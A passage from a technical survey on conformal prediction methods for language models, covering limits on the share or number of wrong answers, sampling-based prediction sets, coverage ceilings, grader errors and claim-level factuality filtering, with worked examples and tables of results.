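In this task, caution means returning more boxes, because missed objects count as errors. The average loss was close to the target, and the 48% is consistent with that, because a method that exactly meets a limit on the average will exceed it on about half of all test samples. The experiment shows how much safety margin each correction adds, but it doesn't show that the uncorrected method broke its guarantee. The theorem behind the reduced target doesn't clearly cover this case, because it requires the most cautious setting to meet that target. The reduced target is about 0.29, and the most cautious setting had an average loss of about 0.32. A limit on the FDR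 always satisfies this requirement, because the most cautious setting can return an empty set.

### Keeping the denominator fixed

The FDP is erratic because its denominator, the length of the list, changes along with the number of wrong answers. Mossina and Friedrich's method for outlining polyps avoids this by dividing by the area originally marked. Dividing by a list's original length works in the same way.

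For Austria, where the original list has ten answers, the fixed-denominator shares for the top five through the top ten are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. These never fall as the list grows, so no correction is necessary. However, the share no longer measures the proportion of wrong answers in the list the reader sees. The top six answers have a fixed-denominator share of 10%, but one in six of them is wrong.

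If the wrong answers left in the final list number at most a fraction τ of the original list's length, they make up at most τ × (original length)/(final length) of the final list. With τ = 10% and a final list half as long as the original, up to 20% of the final list may be wrong. Converting the limit this way doesn't lower the overall probability that it holds, but that probability may be lower for heavily shortened lists than for others.

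In Mossina and Friedrich's experiment, the method did better than this bound suggests. At τ = 10% with the probability cutoff, it kept 70.1% of the marked area. Correct pixels made up 67.6% of the marked area and wrong ones 2.5%, so roughly 3.6% of the area kept was wrong.

### Choosing between a number and a share

Fisch and colleagues limit the number of wrong answers because most of their tasks have few right ones, and they argue that an FDR limit would leave many sets empty in such tasks. Suppose a question has one right answer, which the model ranks tenth. Any list that reaches it also contains the nine wrong answers ranked above it, so the list's FDP is at least 0.9. They conclude that a method with a lower FDR limit must return an empty set, whereas a user might accept nine wrong answers to get the right one.

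This holds for a cap on the FDP of each question, but the FDR is an average over questions. If one question in nine has an FDP of 0.9 and the other eight have an FDP of 0, the average is 0.1, so a 10% FDR limit allows the list of ten with nine wrong answers. A limit of one wrong answer per question on average allows the same pattern, because nine wrong answers over nine questions average one each. The example seems to favour limiting the number of wrong answers because it pairs a generous limit on the number with a strict limit on the share.

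The argument still partly holds in practice, because the same threshold applies to every question. A threshold loose enough to reach tenth place on a hard question will usually let extra answers into other lists. When most questions have only one right answer, those extras add a lot of error, since a second answer raises the FDP to at least one half. Under a 10% limit, the method could include a second guess on only one question in five, even if its first guess was always right.

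Questions with no right answer are worse still, because any answer gives an FDP of 1. In the entity extraction task, a program that proposed one name for every sentence that contains none would have an FDR of at least 20.2%, even if it made no other mistakes. These wrong names would add only 0.2 to the average number of wrong answers, which matters little to a user who can tolerate one or two.

Yet the FDR can also be too lenient, because the FDP never exceeds 1. A set of 100 wrong answers has the same FDP as a single wrong answer. With up to 100 candidates per question, a method could return 100 wrong answers to one question in ten and none to the rest, averaging ten wrong answers per question, and still meet a 10% FDR limit. Fisch and colleagues raise a similar concern that a high FDP cap might allow hundreds of wrong answers on questions with long lists.

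Empty sets can also hide errors, because they count as an FDP of zero. If a method returns nothing for 80% of questions, half of the answers in each remaining set can be wrong under a 10% limit. *Learn then Test* therefore includes a version that averages the FDP only over nonempty sets, a quantity called the positive false discovery rate. This version gives each empty set a loss of α instead of 0, so the average loss over all sets is at most α exactly when the average FDP of the nonempty sets is at most α.

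Even that version gives every nonempty set equal weight, regardless of size. If one search returns 100 molecules of which ten fail, and another returns a single molecule that fails, the average FDP is 55%, but only 11 of the 101 molecules fail. A laboratory that pays for all the tests from one budget cares about the share of failures among all the molecules, which is an error rate across many questions.

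A limit on the number of wrong answers works best when each one costs a fixed amount and the budget doesn't grow with success, or when many questions have one right answer or none. A limit on the share of wrong answers is suitable when questions have many right answers, their number varies widely, and each right answer helps offset the mistakes. If one molecular search has three right answers and another has 50, a limit of five wrong answers may leave the first list mostly wrong and exclude many right answers from the second.

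A user can use Learn then Test to limit both the share and the number of wrong answers, but the limit on the number is harder to certify. Because up to B answers may be wrong, Hoeffding's margin is B times as large for the number as for the share. With 1,000 calibration questions and B = 100, the margin is 0.034 for the share and 3.4 wrong answers for the number, so a limit of five wrong answers would require an observed average of at most 1.6.

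## Open questions: sampling answers from a language model

The methods so far score each candidate on a list, but a language model that writes free-form answers has no such list. Gemma-2B, a small model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, could write about 10²⁷ different five-token answers, too many for any program to score.

A practical substitute is to sample the candidates from the model. A language model can pick each token at random according to its probabilities, so asking it the same question 20 times produces 20 answers that aren't all alike. This list may lack a right answer that the model would have given on a later attempt, and it may contain the same answer in several wordings. A right answer can also have more wordings than any answer key lists, so researchers define what counts as right with an admission function, a rule or grader that gives each generated answer a 1 if it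 is acceptable and a 0 otherwise.

### Sampling until the set looks sufficient

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, use calibration to decide when to stop sampling. An artificial case shows the idea. If every sample had the same chance of 0.3 of being acceptable, independently of the others, seven samples would all fail with probability 0.7⁷, or about 8%, so seven would be enough for 90% coverage. In reality nobody knows this chance, and it varies from question to question. The method therefore relies on scores and calibrates them. For a new question:

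1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below a threshold λ₂.
3. Discard it if its similarity to any answer already in the set is above a threshold λ₁.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the confidence score of the whole set has reached a threshold λ₃.
5. Go back to step 1, unless the number of samples has reached a fixed maximum, which was 20 in the experiments.

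The quality score is the model's own probability for the answer, adjusted for length because longer texts have lower probabilities. ROUGE-L measures similarity from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Quach and colleagues tried three measures of the set's confidence: the number of samples taken, the highest quality score in the set, and the sum of the quality scores.

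The guarantee is

P( P(the set contains at least one acceptable answer | calibration set) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over new questions and the outer one is over calibration sets. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration sets give a threshold with coverage of 80% or more. The proof requires questions drawn independently from a single source, so it does not apply to successive turns of a conversation.

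The three thresholds interact. A stricter quality threshold removes weak answers, but it can prolong the sampling, which may bring in other answers. The combinations of thresholds therefore cannot all be ranked from strict to loose, so Quach and colleagues use Learn then Test, which tests each combination separately. A calibration question fails, with a loss of 1, if its set contains no acceptable answer. If m of n questions fail, the p-value is the chance that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability ε is at most m. For example, with 100 questions, ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, a single combination passes if at most 22 questions fail.

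A grid of 100 values for each of the three thresholds has a million combinations, and a Bonferroni correction for so many tests would be very strict. Quach and colleagues instead use one part of the labelled data to find the combinations with the best trade-offs between coverage and a penalty, which gives equal weight to the size of the set and the share of samples taken after the first acceptable one. They order these combinations from most to least likely to pass, then run fixed sequence testing in that order on another part of the data. Among the combinations that pass, they choose the one with the lowest penalty. If no combination passes, the method reports that it can't meet the target.

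### Early results, and what the rejection rule leaves in

The experiments covered three tasks, each with its own admission function:

| Task | Model | What counts as acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B | An exact match with a reference answer, ignoring case, articles and punctuation |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | T5-XL, fine-tuned | A ROUGE-L score of at least 0.35 against a human summary |
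| Chest X-ray reports (MIMIC-CXR) | An image network joined to GPT-2 small, fine-tuned | A labelling program assigns the same 14 labels as it does to the radiologist's report |

Over 100 random splits of the data, the average share of sets without an acceptable answer often came close to the target and never exceeded it. On the trivia questions, stopping sampling based on the highest or the summed quality score gave sets that were, on average over the targets, less than half the size of those from a fixed number of samples. On the two tasks with longer texts, taking a fixed number of samples gave sets of competitive size but wasted more samples than stopping based on the highest score.

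These early results come from old models, and a current model would probably need fewer samples. Some targets were also modest. In the X-ray examples that Quach and colleagues print, ε is 0.7, so the method guarantees an acceptable report in only 30% of sets.

The rejection steps shorten the sets, but the guarantee doesn't limit the wrong answers that remain. A set with one acceptable answer and 19 unacceptable ones counts as a success. Calibration chooses the quality threshold to lower the cost while preserving coverage, and sometimes the best choice is no threshold. In the printed news examples, the chosen threshold was minus infinity, so the method discarded summaries only for being too similar to others. In one X-ray example, it returned three reports, and the first two were unacceptable.

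Removing near-duplicates can remove a right answer. "He was born in 1931" shares four of its five words with "He was born in 1932", so a strict similarity threshold would discard whichever was sampled later, even if it is right. Calibration is based on the final sets, so it accounts for these losses and can choose a looser threshold if they are too common.

Learn then Test could enforce a limit on wrong answers as well as coverage, but Quach and colleagues tested only for coverage. With a weak model, there may be no combination of thresholds that satisfies both requirements.

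### A separate guarantee for sentences

*Conformal Language Modeling* also contains a second procedure, which does limit errors. It splits each answer in the set into components, such as phrases or sentences, gives each component a confidence score, and keeps those that score at least γ. In the experiments every component was a sentence. A separate admission function judges whether a component is acceptable. The guarantee is

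P( P(every component kept is acceptable | calibration set) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is the inner-set guarantee with sentences as the candidates, so it bounds the chance of keeping any false sentence. The bound itself holds with a specified probability over the random draw of the calibration set.

Quach and colleagues calibrate γ on the sentences of all 20 samples, even though the final set usually contains fewer answers. Dropping an answer can't add a false sentence, so a limit that holds for all 20 samples also holds for any selection from them. Calibrating on all 20 makes γ stricter than most sets require, but it also keeps γ from depending on the other three thresholds, so a user can calibrate the two procedures separately. Both guarantees then hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

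A classifier built to judge sentences recovered more of the reference text than the model's own probabilities did. For the news summaries, the classifier was a network trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Under such a strict limit, the method kept a sentence from the three X-ray reports mentioned above saying from which angles the image was taken, and another saying that the outline of the heart was normal. For a patient with an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, it kept nothing, although α was 0.7, which allowed a false sentence in up to 70% of sets. Later methods apply the same idea to a single long answer by removing doubtful claims.

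### When the model never samples a right answer

If the model never samples an answer, no threshold can put that answer in the set. Several papers from 2026 measure how often this happens.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, split the risk of a set without a right answer into two parts:

P(miss) = P(never sampled) + P(filtered out | sampled) × P(sampled).

Counting is enough to bound the first part. Let f be the number of the n calibration questions for which none of the M samples is right. If the calibration questions and a new question are exchangeable, the chance that none of the M samples is right for the new question is at most the average of (f + 1)/(n + 1) over calibration sets.

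The table shows the share of TriviaQA questions for which Llama 3.1 models never sampled a right answer. Hu and colleagues used two kinds of grader. One accepts an answer if a network scores its similarity to the reference answer above a cutoff. The other requires mutual entailment, meaning that a network classifies the answer and the reference answer as following from each other.

| Model and grader | 5 samples | 10 samples | 15 samples | 20 samples |
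|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, similarity cutoff 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 8B, similarity cutoff 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| 8B, mutual entailment | 17.8% | 13.8% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| 70B, mutual entailment | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

Each additional set of samples helps less than the one before. With mutual entailment, going from five to ten samples lowers the smaller model's rate by 4.0 percentage points, but going from 15 to 20 lowers it by only 1.2. The larger model does better with five samples than the smaller one with 20. The choice of grader matters more than the number of samples or the size of the model, since raising the similarity cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the rate at 20 samples by 17. The bound was never more than 0.06 points above the measured rate, which is unsurprising because Hu and colleagues drew calibration and test questions from the same pool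 and averaged over 500 splits.

They limit the second part of the risk by calibrating a filter on the model's uncertainty about the reference answer. Every calibration question has a reference answer, so they can include the questions for which sampling failed. If the filter removes all right answers with probability at most α, the total risk is at most the first bound plus α. This bound is about 17% for the larger model with five samples and α = 10%. The smaller model, when judged by mutual entailment, cannot reach 90% coverage even with 20 samples and no filter.

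The limit on the filter needs an assumption beyond exchangeable questions. When sampling produces a right answer to a new question, the score of the best right sample must behave like the scores of the calibration references, even though some of those references come from questions the model failed. Hu and colleagues argue that including the failed questions can only loosen the threshold, which protects coverage. A looser threshold also lets in more wrong answers.

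Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, use the same count to calculate a floor, f/(n + 1), below which no error target is attainable. They tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six collections of questions, including medical and financial ones, with 20 samples per question. Coverage typically fell short of its target when the error target was below the floor, and met or closely tracked its target when the error target was above the floor.

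Their floor leaves out the added 1 that their threshold rule includes, so a target can be just above the floor and still have no valid threshold. With 2,000 calibration questions and 200 failures, the floor is 9.995%, but the rule only works for targets of at least 10.045%, a gap that hardly matters at this sample size. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same floor by giving an infinite nonconformity score to every calibration question with no correct sampled answer. If too many scores are infinite, the threshold is infinite too, and the method returns every answer it sampled.

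This is how an unattainable coverage target fills a set with wrong answers. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, sampled 50 answers to each question, ten for each of five rephrasings, and grouped them by meaning. A question is matchable if its reference answer matches one of the groups, and coverage can't exceed the share of matchable questions. Azizi set a coverage target of 90% for three models on six collections. Only two of the 18 combinations reached it. In 16 of them, coverage was exactly equal to the ceiling, as in all nine of these:

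| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 53.3% | 36.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 81.1% | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 67.8% | 37.3% | 20.7% |

PopQA contains questions about people and things of varying fame, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-4. Gemma's sets for SimpleQA contained 1.66 distinct answers on average. If each set contained at most one right answer, about seven of every eight returned answers were wrong.

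All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model would have a higher ceiling. But increasing size alone can bring only a small gain. Across all six collections combined, the share of matchable questions rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B.

Azizi also trained a classifier to predict from a question's wording whether it would be matchable, and calibrated separately on the questions the classifier accepted. Let ρ be the share of accepted questions that are not matchable. Coverage among the accepted questions then lies between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ, so wrongly accepting questions lowers the upper bound. Average coverage was 74% among accepted questions, still well below the target, and 65% among all questions. The accepted questions are a different and presumably easier group, so the higher figure isn't a gain in coverage on the same questions.

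Another response is to adapt the threshold to the question. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) does this so that coverage holds across groups of easy and hard prompts. In the paper's simulated data, the method gave harder prompts looser thresholds, because right answers to those prompts have worse scores. Someone who wants few wrong answers would want tighter thresholds on hard prompts, because those prompts also have more wrong candidates.

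### Applying the count limit to sampled answers

The k-FP limit of Fisch and colleagues carries over to sampled answers with little change. The user first fixes the prompt, the number of samples M, and the rules for merging, grading and scoring. Then:

1. Sample M answers to each of the n calibration questions.
2. Merge answers that mean the same, and choose one wording of each to show the reader.
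3. Grade each of these answers.
4. Rank them, for example by how many of the M samples each one accounts for, and form nested sets from the top of the ranking down.
5. Score each set, for example by adding up one minus each member's share of the samples.
6. Calibrate the threshold as for any k-FP limit, with M in place of B.
7. For a new question, sample, merge, rank and score in the same way. Return the largest set that scores below the threshold, or nothing if none does.

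M can replace B, the largest possible number of wrong answers, because M samples can't contain more than M of them.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" 20 times, giving Canberra 12 times, Sydney five times and Melbourne three times. The nested sets score 0.40, 1.15 and 2.00, so a threshold of 1.1 returns Canberra alone, and a threshold of 1.2 adds Sydney. If the answers were split evenly among ten cities, the first two sets would score 0.90 and 1.80, and either threshold would return only one city. These scores are rough because a model can repeat the same mistake 20 times, but the limit on wrong answers still holds.

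The theorem applies because each question, together with its samples and grades, forms one unit. If the questions are exchangeable and the same procedure generates and grades the samples for each, the units are exchangeable too. The samples for a single question may depend on each other in any way, and the proof doesn't require any of them to be correct.

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that applied a count limit to sampled answers in this way. The method follows from the theorem, but it is unknown how much recall it would leave.

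### A missing answer costs recall, not validity

If a model never samples a right answer to 20% of questions, coverage can't exceed 80%, whatever the threshold. A limit of one wrong answer per question on average can still be met, because the method can return a single guess or none, but recall is zero on the 20% of questions with no right answer sampled.

If none of the sampled answers to a question is correct, any answer the method returns is wrong and counts toward the limit. In Azizi's test of Gemma on SimpleQA, 79.3% of questions had no correct sample. Returning the top answer to every question would produce an average of at least 0.79 wrong answers per question, which is within a limit of 1 but above a limit of 0.5. To meet the limit of 0.5, the method would have to return nothing for at least 37% of the questions without a correct sample.

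For coverage, extra samples can only raise the highest level achievable, so their main drawback is computing time. The limit on the average count must also allow for the new question having as many as M wrong answers, where M is the number of samples, so a larger M leaves less room for wrong answers on the calibration questions. With 999 calibration questions and k = 1, going from 20 samples to 200 lowers the allowance from 0.98 to 0.80 wrong answers per calibration question. The (k, δ) limit does not require this reduction.

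The limit on wrong answers holds even for a model that never finds a right answer, so readers can't use it to tell whether one is missing. Users who need to know how often the model fails to sample a right answer can estimate this from the same calibration questions with no extra work, as Hu and colleagues do.

### How merging and grading change the count

The merging rule determines what counts as one wrong answer. If it is too cautious, "Sydney" and "Sydney, New South Wales" count as two mistakes, although a reader would see one. The limit on the number of wrong wordings still holds, and there are even fewer distinct mistakes. But repeated wordings count toward the limit, so the threshold is stricter and the sets contain fewer right answers.

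Merging answers too freely is more dangerous. If the rule puts "1931" and "1932" in one group, and the grader accepts the group because 1931 is right, but the reader sees 1932, that wrong answer is never counted. Azizi's matching rule has this weakness because it checks the members of a group as well as the wording that represents it. Grading only the wording that the reader will see avoids the problem.

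The method uses the same similarity network to group the answers and to match them to the reference. In Azizi's own checks, replacing only this network raised the share of matchable TriviaQA questions for Qwen3-8B from 78% to 100%, even though the generated answers were the same. Coverage on the test questions rose from 81% to 100%, and the average set shrank from 1.82 answers to exactly one. The new network rated almost everything as similar, so the method merged answers with different meanings and matched them to the reference.

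Answers can also be merged after calibration. Li and colleagues merge answers with a similarity above 0.9 within each finished set, which makes the sets smaller. Like any deletion, this can't break a limit on the number of wrong answers, but it carries a small risk of reducing coverage, because the deleted wording may be the only acceptable one.

Both guarantees also depend on how well the admission function identifies correct answers. Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*, used Conformal Language Modeling to generate logic programs for puzzles about the relative positions of objects. Their admission function accepted any program that a parser could read. With this function, the theorem guarantees a set with at least one program that parses, but that program may still encode the puzzle incorrectly.

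The graders in *Conformal Language Modeling* also miss some errors. Quach and colleagues report that the one acceptable X-ray report among the three put a scar in the wrong lung, and that the grader missed this because its 14 labels don't distinguish left from right. For single sentences, the grader requires a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.4 with some sentence in the reference. "There is an effusion" shares three of its four words with "There is no effusion", so it scores 0.75 and passes, although it means the opposite.

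Quach and colleagues prove that coverage still holds if the grader used for calibration is too strict, meaning that it rejects some acceptable answers but never accepts an unacceptable one. The count limit also holds, because a strict grader counts every wrong answer and some right ones, so the true number of wrong answers in any set is at most the graded number. An exact match with a list of reference answers is usually strict in this sense, because it marks an unlisted spelling as wrong. However, strictness makes the sets grow under a coverage guarantee, since they must contain an answer the grader accepts, and they take in more wrong answers as a result, whereas under a count limit the sets shrink and lose right answers.

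If a grader is too lenient, the user can correct for this by lowering the limit, provided the grader's error rate is known. If the grader accepts a share b of the wrong answers that the method returns, and the average number of wrong answers it counts is at most k, the true average can be as high as k/(1 − b). With k = 1 and b = 0.2, the maximum is 1.25 wrong answers per question, and calibrating with a limit of 0.8 would reduce it to 1. Estimating b requires people to check a sample of the returned answers. Sampling from all generated answers could make the estimate too low, because the wrong answers that pass the threshold are likely to be the most plausible ones, which a grader is more likely to accept.

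## Long answers: removing claims until few or none are false

A short answer is right or wrong as a whole, but a longer one, such as a biography or a page of medical advice, often mixes true statements with false ones. Discarding all of it because of one mistake would waste the true statements. The sentence filter in *Conformal Language Modeling* keeps only trustworthy sentences from a set of 20 samples. Most later methods split a single answer into claims that can be checked separately, and treat those claims as the candidates. The claims left after filtering form the prediction set, and each false claim among them is a false positive.

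Without a filter, long answers are rarely free of errors. If a text makes 20 claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, all 20 are true only 36% of the time.

### Finding the threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed the method on which most of this work builds, and called it conformal factuality. It works as follows:

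1. Let the model answer n calibration questions, split each answer into claims, and have people label every claim as true or false.
2. Give each claim a score, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at and above which every claim the filter keeps is true. Call these values r₁, …, rₙ.
4. Sort them and take the k-th smallest as the threshold t, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
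5. For a new question, let the model answer, split and score the answer, and keep only the claims that score above t. Then merge these claims into readable text.

The value in step 3 is the score of the false claim that looks most plausible. If an answer has no false claims, the value is the lowest possible score.

If the questions are exchangeable and α is at least 1/(n + 1), then

1 − α ≤ P(every claim kept is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

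The upper bound requires that no two recorded values are equal, so Mohri and Hashimoto add tiny random numbers to the scores. The proof is the ranking argument for inner sets, with claims as the candidates and a limit of k = 0 wrong claims.

For example, suppose that a model writes a short biography of Marie Curie:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was a physicist and chemist | 0.98 | yes |
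| She was born in Warsaw | 0.95 | yes |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | 0.90 | yes |
| She died in Paris | 0.70 | no |
| She was the first woman professor at the University of Paris | 0.60 | yes |
| She had two daughters | 0.55 | yes |

Suppose nine calibration answers have recorded values of 0, 0, 0.31, 0.45, 0.52, 0.64, 0.73, 0.82 and 0.94. With α = 0.2, k is 8 and the threshold is 0.82, so the filter keeps the first three claims and removes one false claim and two true ones. With α = 0.4, k is 6 and the threshold falls to 0.64, so the false claim stays in.

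Mohri and Hashimoto derived this filter from ordinary coverage. An answer is correct if the full truth implies it, so each answer corresponds to the set of all statements that imply it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" corresponds to a larger set than "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky", because more statements imply it. Removing detail from an answer enlarges this set, just as loosening the threshold enlarges an ordinary prediction set. The answer is correct exactly when the set contains the truth, so a guarantee that the set covers the truth is also a guarantee that the answer contains no false claims.

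### How much of GPT-4's text survived

In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims, scored the claims and merged those that remained after filtering. The most useful score came from asking GPT-4 the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers supported the claim. They checked the answers to 50 questions from each of three collections by hand, because they had found many errors in earlier labels from crowd workers.

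| Questions | Answers with no false claim, before filtering | After filtering | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (biographies) | 25–30% | 80% | about half |
| NaturalQuestions (Google searches) | 78% | 93% | about three quarters |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 75% | 95% | about 90%, for a gain of 15 points |

These figures are out of date, since GPT-4 is far behind current models, and they are only rough estimates because each collection had just 50 questions. With samples this small, the results also depend heavily on the calibration set. Mohri and Hashimoto split each collection in half 1,000 times, using 25 questions for calibration and 25 for testing. The average share of error-free answers was close to the target, but the share varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

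Most biographies lost about half their claims at the 80% target but still contained some information, while some lost all of them. For one athlete, the filtered reply only expressed uncertainty and recommended a search engine.

The guarantee can fail at the last step, when GPT-4 merges the remaining claims into prose. The theorem assumes that merging neither adds nor removes claims, but GPT-4 could add a fact that was never tested against the threshold. Showing the list of claims next to the text would let readers check whether any were added or left out.

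### Thresholds that depend on the question

Conformal factuality applies one threshold to every question, so its results can be good on average but poor on some topics. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, checked for this in biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of people with a Wikipedia article. They grouped these people by how many views their article received in January 2023. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with popularity, and biographies of people who probably appear less often in the model's training data were substantially less reliable.

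They let the threshold be a function g of the question and fit it by quantile regression, which minimizes a total penalty over the calibration answers. Let r be the value recorded for a calibration answer, and g the threshold the function gives it. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 × (r − g) if the threshold is too low to remove the answer's most plausible false claim, and 0.1 × (g − r) if it is higher than necessary. If g must be the same for every question, the best fit is the 90th percentile of the recorded values, which is essentially the ordinary threshold. If g can differ between groups, each group gets its own 90th percentile. Groups may overlap, so a medical question can belong to one group for its topic and another for its source. The function then adds up a term for each group the question belongs to, and all the terms are fitted together.

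To get an exact guarantee, the method includes the new question in the fit. Nobody knows its value of r, so the method considers every possible value, refits g for each, and finds the highest value that doesn't exceed its own fitted threshold. That value becomes the cutoff. After a small random adjustment,

P(every claim kept is true | question in G) = 1 − α for every group G.

This approach needs a list of groups in advance. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) instead train a small neural network to predict the right threshold from the wording of the question. They then use separate data to calibrate the ratio of the threshold each answer needed to the predicted one. The overall guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor.

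The experiments used long answers about eight kinds of subject, with 300 answers for each. A single threshold calibrated on inventions and landmarks together met the target overall, but answers about inventions were more reliable than required and answers about landmarks were less reliable than required. The predicted thresholds brought both close to the target. The theorem doesn't guarantee this improvement, because it covers only the average over all questions.

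Neither approach gives a model more information about obscure subjects. In the biography test, Cherian and colleagues got actual error rates to match the stated ones at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about little-known ones.

### Tolerating a few false claims

In that test, an answer failed only if more than three false claims remained. The available scores separated true from false claims less well in biographies than in medical answers, and Cherian and colleagues found that a stricter rule would have forced them either to remove too much text or to offer only a weak guarantee.

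This is (k, δ)-FP validity with k = 3, so the method records the score of the fourth most plausible false claim instead of the first. The same construction works for any loss that never rises when the filter removes a claim and is zero for an empty answer. A user could therefore weight dangerous errors more heavily than trivial ones, for instance by counting a wrong dose as four mistakes and a wrong publication date as one.

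Because the limit is on the number of false claims, a short answer can meet it even if every claim is false. Cherian and colleagues suggest allowing some false claims for requests where errors do little harm or are unavoidable, such as one for ten holiday ideas.

### Promising less in order to keep more

Another way to keep more text is to lower the guaranteed probability when a question is hard. Cherian and colleagues give the example of a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. To guarantee a 90% probability that no false claim remained, the ordinary filter had to remove nearly all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's reply. Their method kept almost the entire reply, with a stated probability of 63%.

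The method first uses separate data to learn which level α would let it keep at least 70% of the claims in an answer. It then uses that level in the quantile regression, so each calibration question has its own α. If the groups in the regression include ranges of the stated probability, the guarantee also covers those probabilities. For example, of the answers with a stated probability between 70% and 80%, a share within that same range will have no false claims. The method was tested on MedLFQA, a collection of medical questions, using 100 random splits with 2,354 calibration questions and 500 test questions each. The stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well, and most answers kept at least 70% of their claims.

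At a stated reliability of 63%, more than one such answer in three still contains an unsupported claim. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* that variable levels are unsuitable for high-stakes uses that need a fixed guarantee. A doctor who can accept one faulty answer in ten gains little from a longer answer with a warning that it is less reliable than that. A reader who will check every claim anyway may find the longer answer more useful.

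### Better scores

At a fixed level, the main way to keep more text is to use better scores, and current scores are far from perfect. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared how well six measures of a model's uncertainty identified false claims, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect measure would score 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of claims that are false. For the small model Mistral 7B, the best measure scored 0.36 and a random one 0.19. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 0.24 and 0.14.

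Cherian and colleagues train the score to keep as many claims as possible. They combine four existing measures:

- how often the claim reappears in other sampled answers
- the confidence the model states when asked about the claim
- the probability the model assigns to a one-word verdict on the claim
- the claim's position in the answer

The number of claims kept depends on the threshold, which depends on the scores of all the calibration answers. The threshold usually changes smoothly with the weights used to combine the measures, and its rate of change can be calculated, so a standard optimisation method can adjust the weights step by step. On the medical questions, with a guaranteed 90% probability of no false claims, the trained combination kept 39% of the claims on average, against 24% for the first measure alone. This is a large relative gain, but the filter still removed about three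 fifths of the claims.

A cutoff applied to each claim separately does not account for how many claims pass it. Fisch and colleagues addressed this weakness for ordinary prediction sets with their sum score. For claims, Noh and colleagues multiply the probabilities, starting with the most trustworthy claim, and stop before the product falls below a calibrated threshold. In the Marie Curie example, the products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.59, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps three claims.

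If the probabilities were exact and the claims independent, this rule would keep as many claims as possible for a given chance of error. Calibration still provides the guarantee when the probabilities are estimated. Noh and colleagues calibrate each group of questions separately and average the judgments of several language models to improve the estimates. They report that the method met its targets and kept substantially more claims than either earlier method.

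### Limiting the share of false claims

A reader of a long answer may care more about the proportion of false claims than about their number. Mohri and Hashimoto's method can already limit that proportion. The user chooses a share a of claims that must be true, and step 3 records the lowest threshold at and above which at least that share of the kept claims is true. The guarantee becomes

P(at least a share a of the claims kept is true) ≥ 1 − α.

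The words "at and above" now matter, because the share can fall and rise again as the filter lets in more claims. In the Marie Curie answer, with a = 0.7, the false claim ranks fourth, so at worst one claim in four is false, and the answer places no limit on the threshold. If the false claim had ranked third, one claim in three would have been false at that point, and its score would have been the recorded value, even though only one of the six claims in the complete answer is false.

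Mohri and Hashimoto required 70% of claims to be true in biographies, 80% in mathematics and 90% in answers to Google searches. The filter removed fewer claims than it did under the strict rule, but Mohri and Hashimoto call the gains small.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the average share of claims that are false, which is the FDR when the returned answers are claims. Most of the paper is about how far a newly trained model may depart from an older one known to be safe, but for medical answers it uses a simpler part of the method, a version of conformal risk control for losses that aren't monotone. This version starts with the strictest threshold, loosens it step by step, and stops before the first step where the average loss, including the usual allowance for the new question, exceeds the target.

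The usual method for such losses takes each answer's highest loss at the current or any stricter threshold, then averages these across answers. Averaging across answers first and then taking the highest average is less cautious. For example, two answers might each keep five claims at a strict threshold and ten at a looser one. The first has one false claim, which is among its top five, so its false share falls from 20% to 10%. The second has one false claim, which is among the next five, so its share rises from 0 to 10%. The average share is 10% at both thresholds. But the two answers' highest shares are 20% and 10%, which average 15%, so the usual method would reject the looser threshold at a 10% target.

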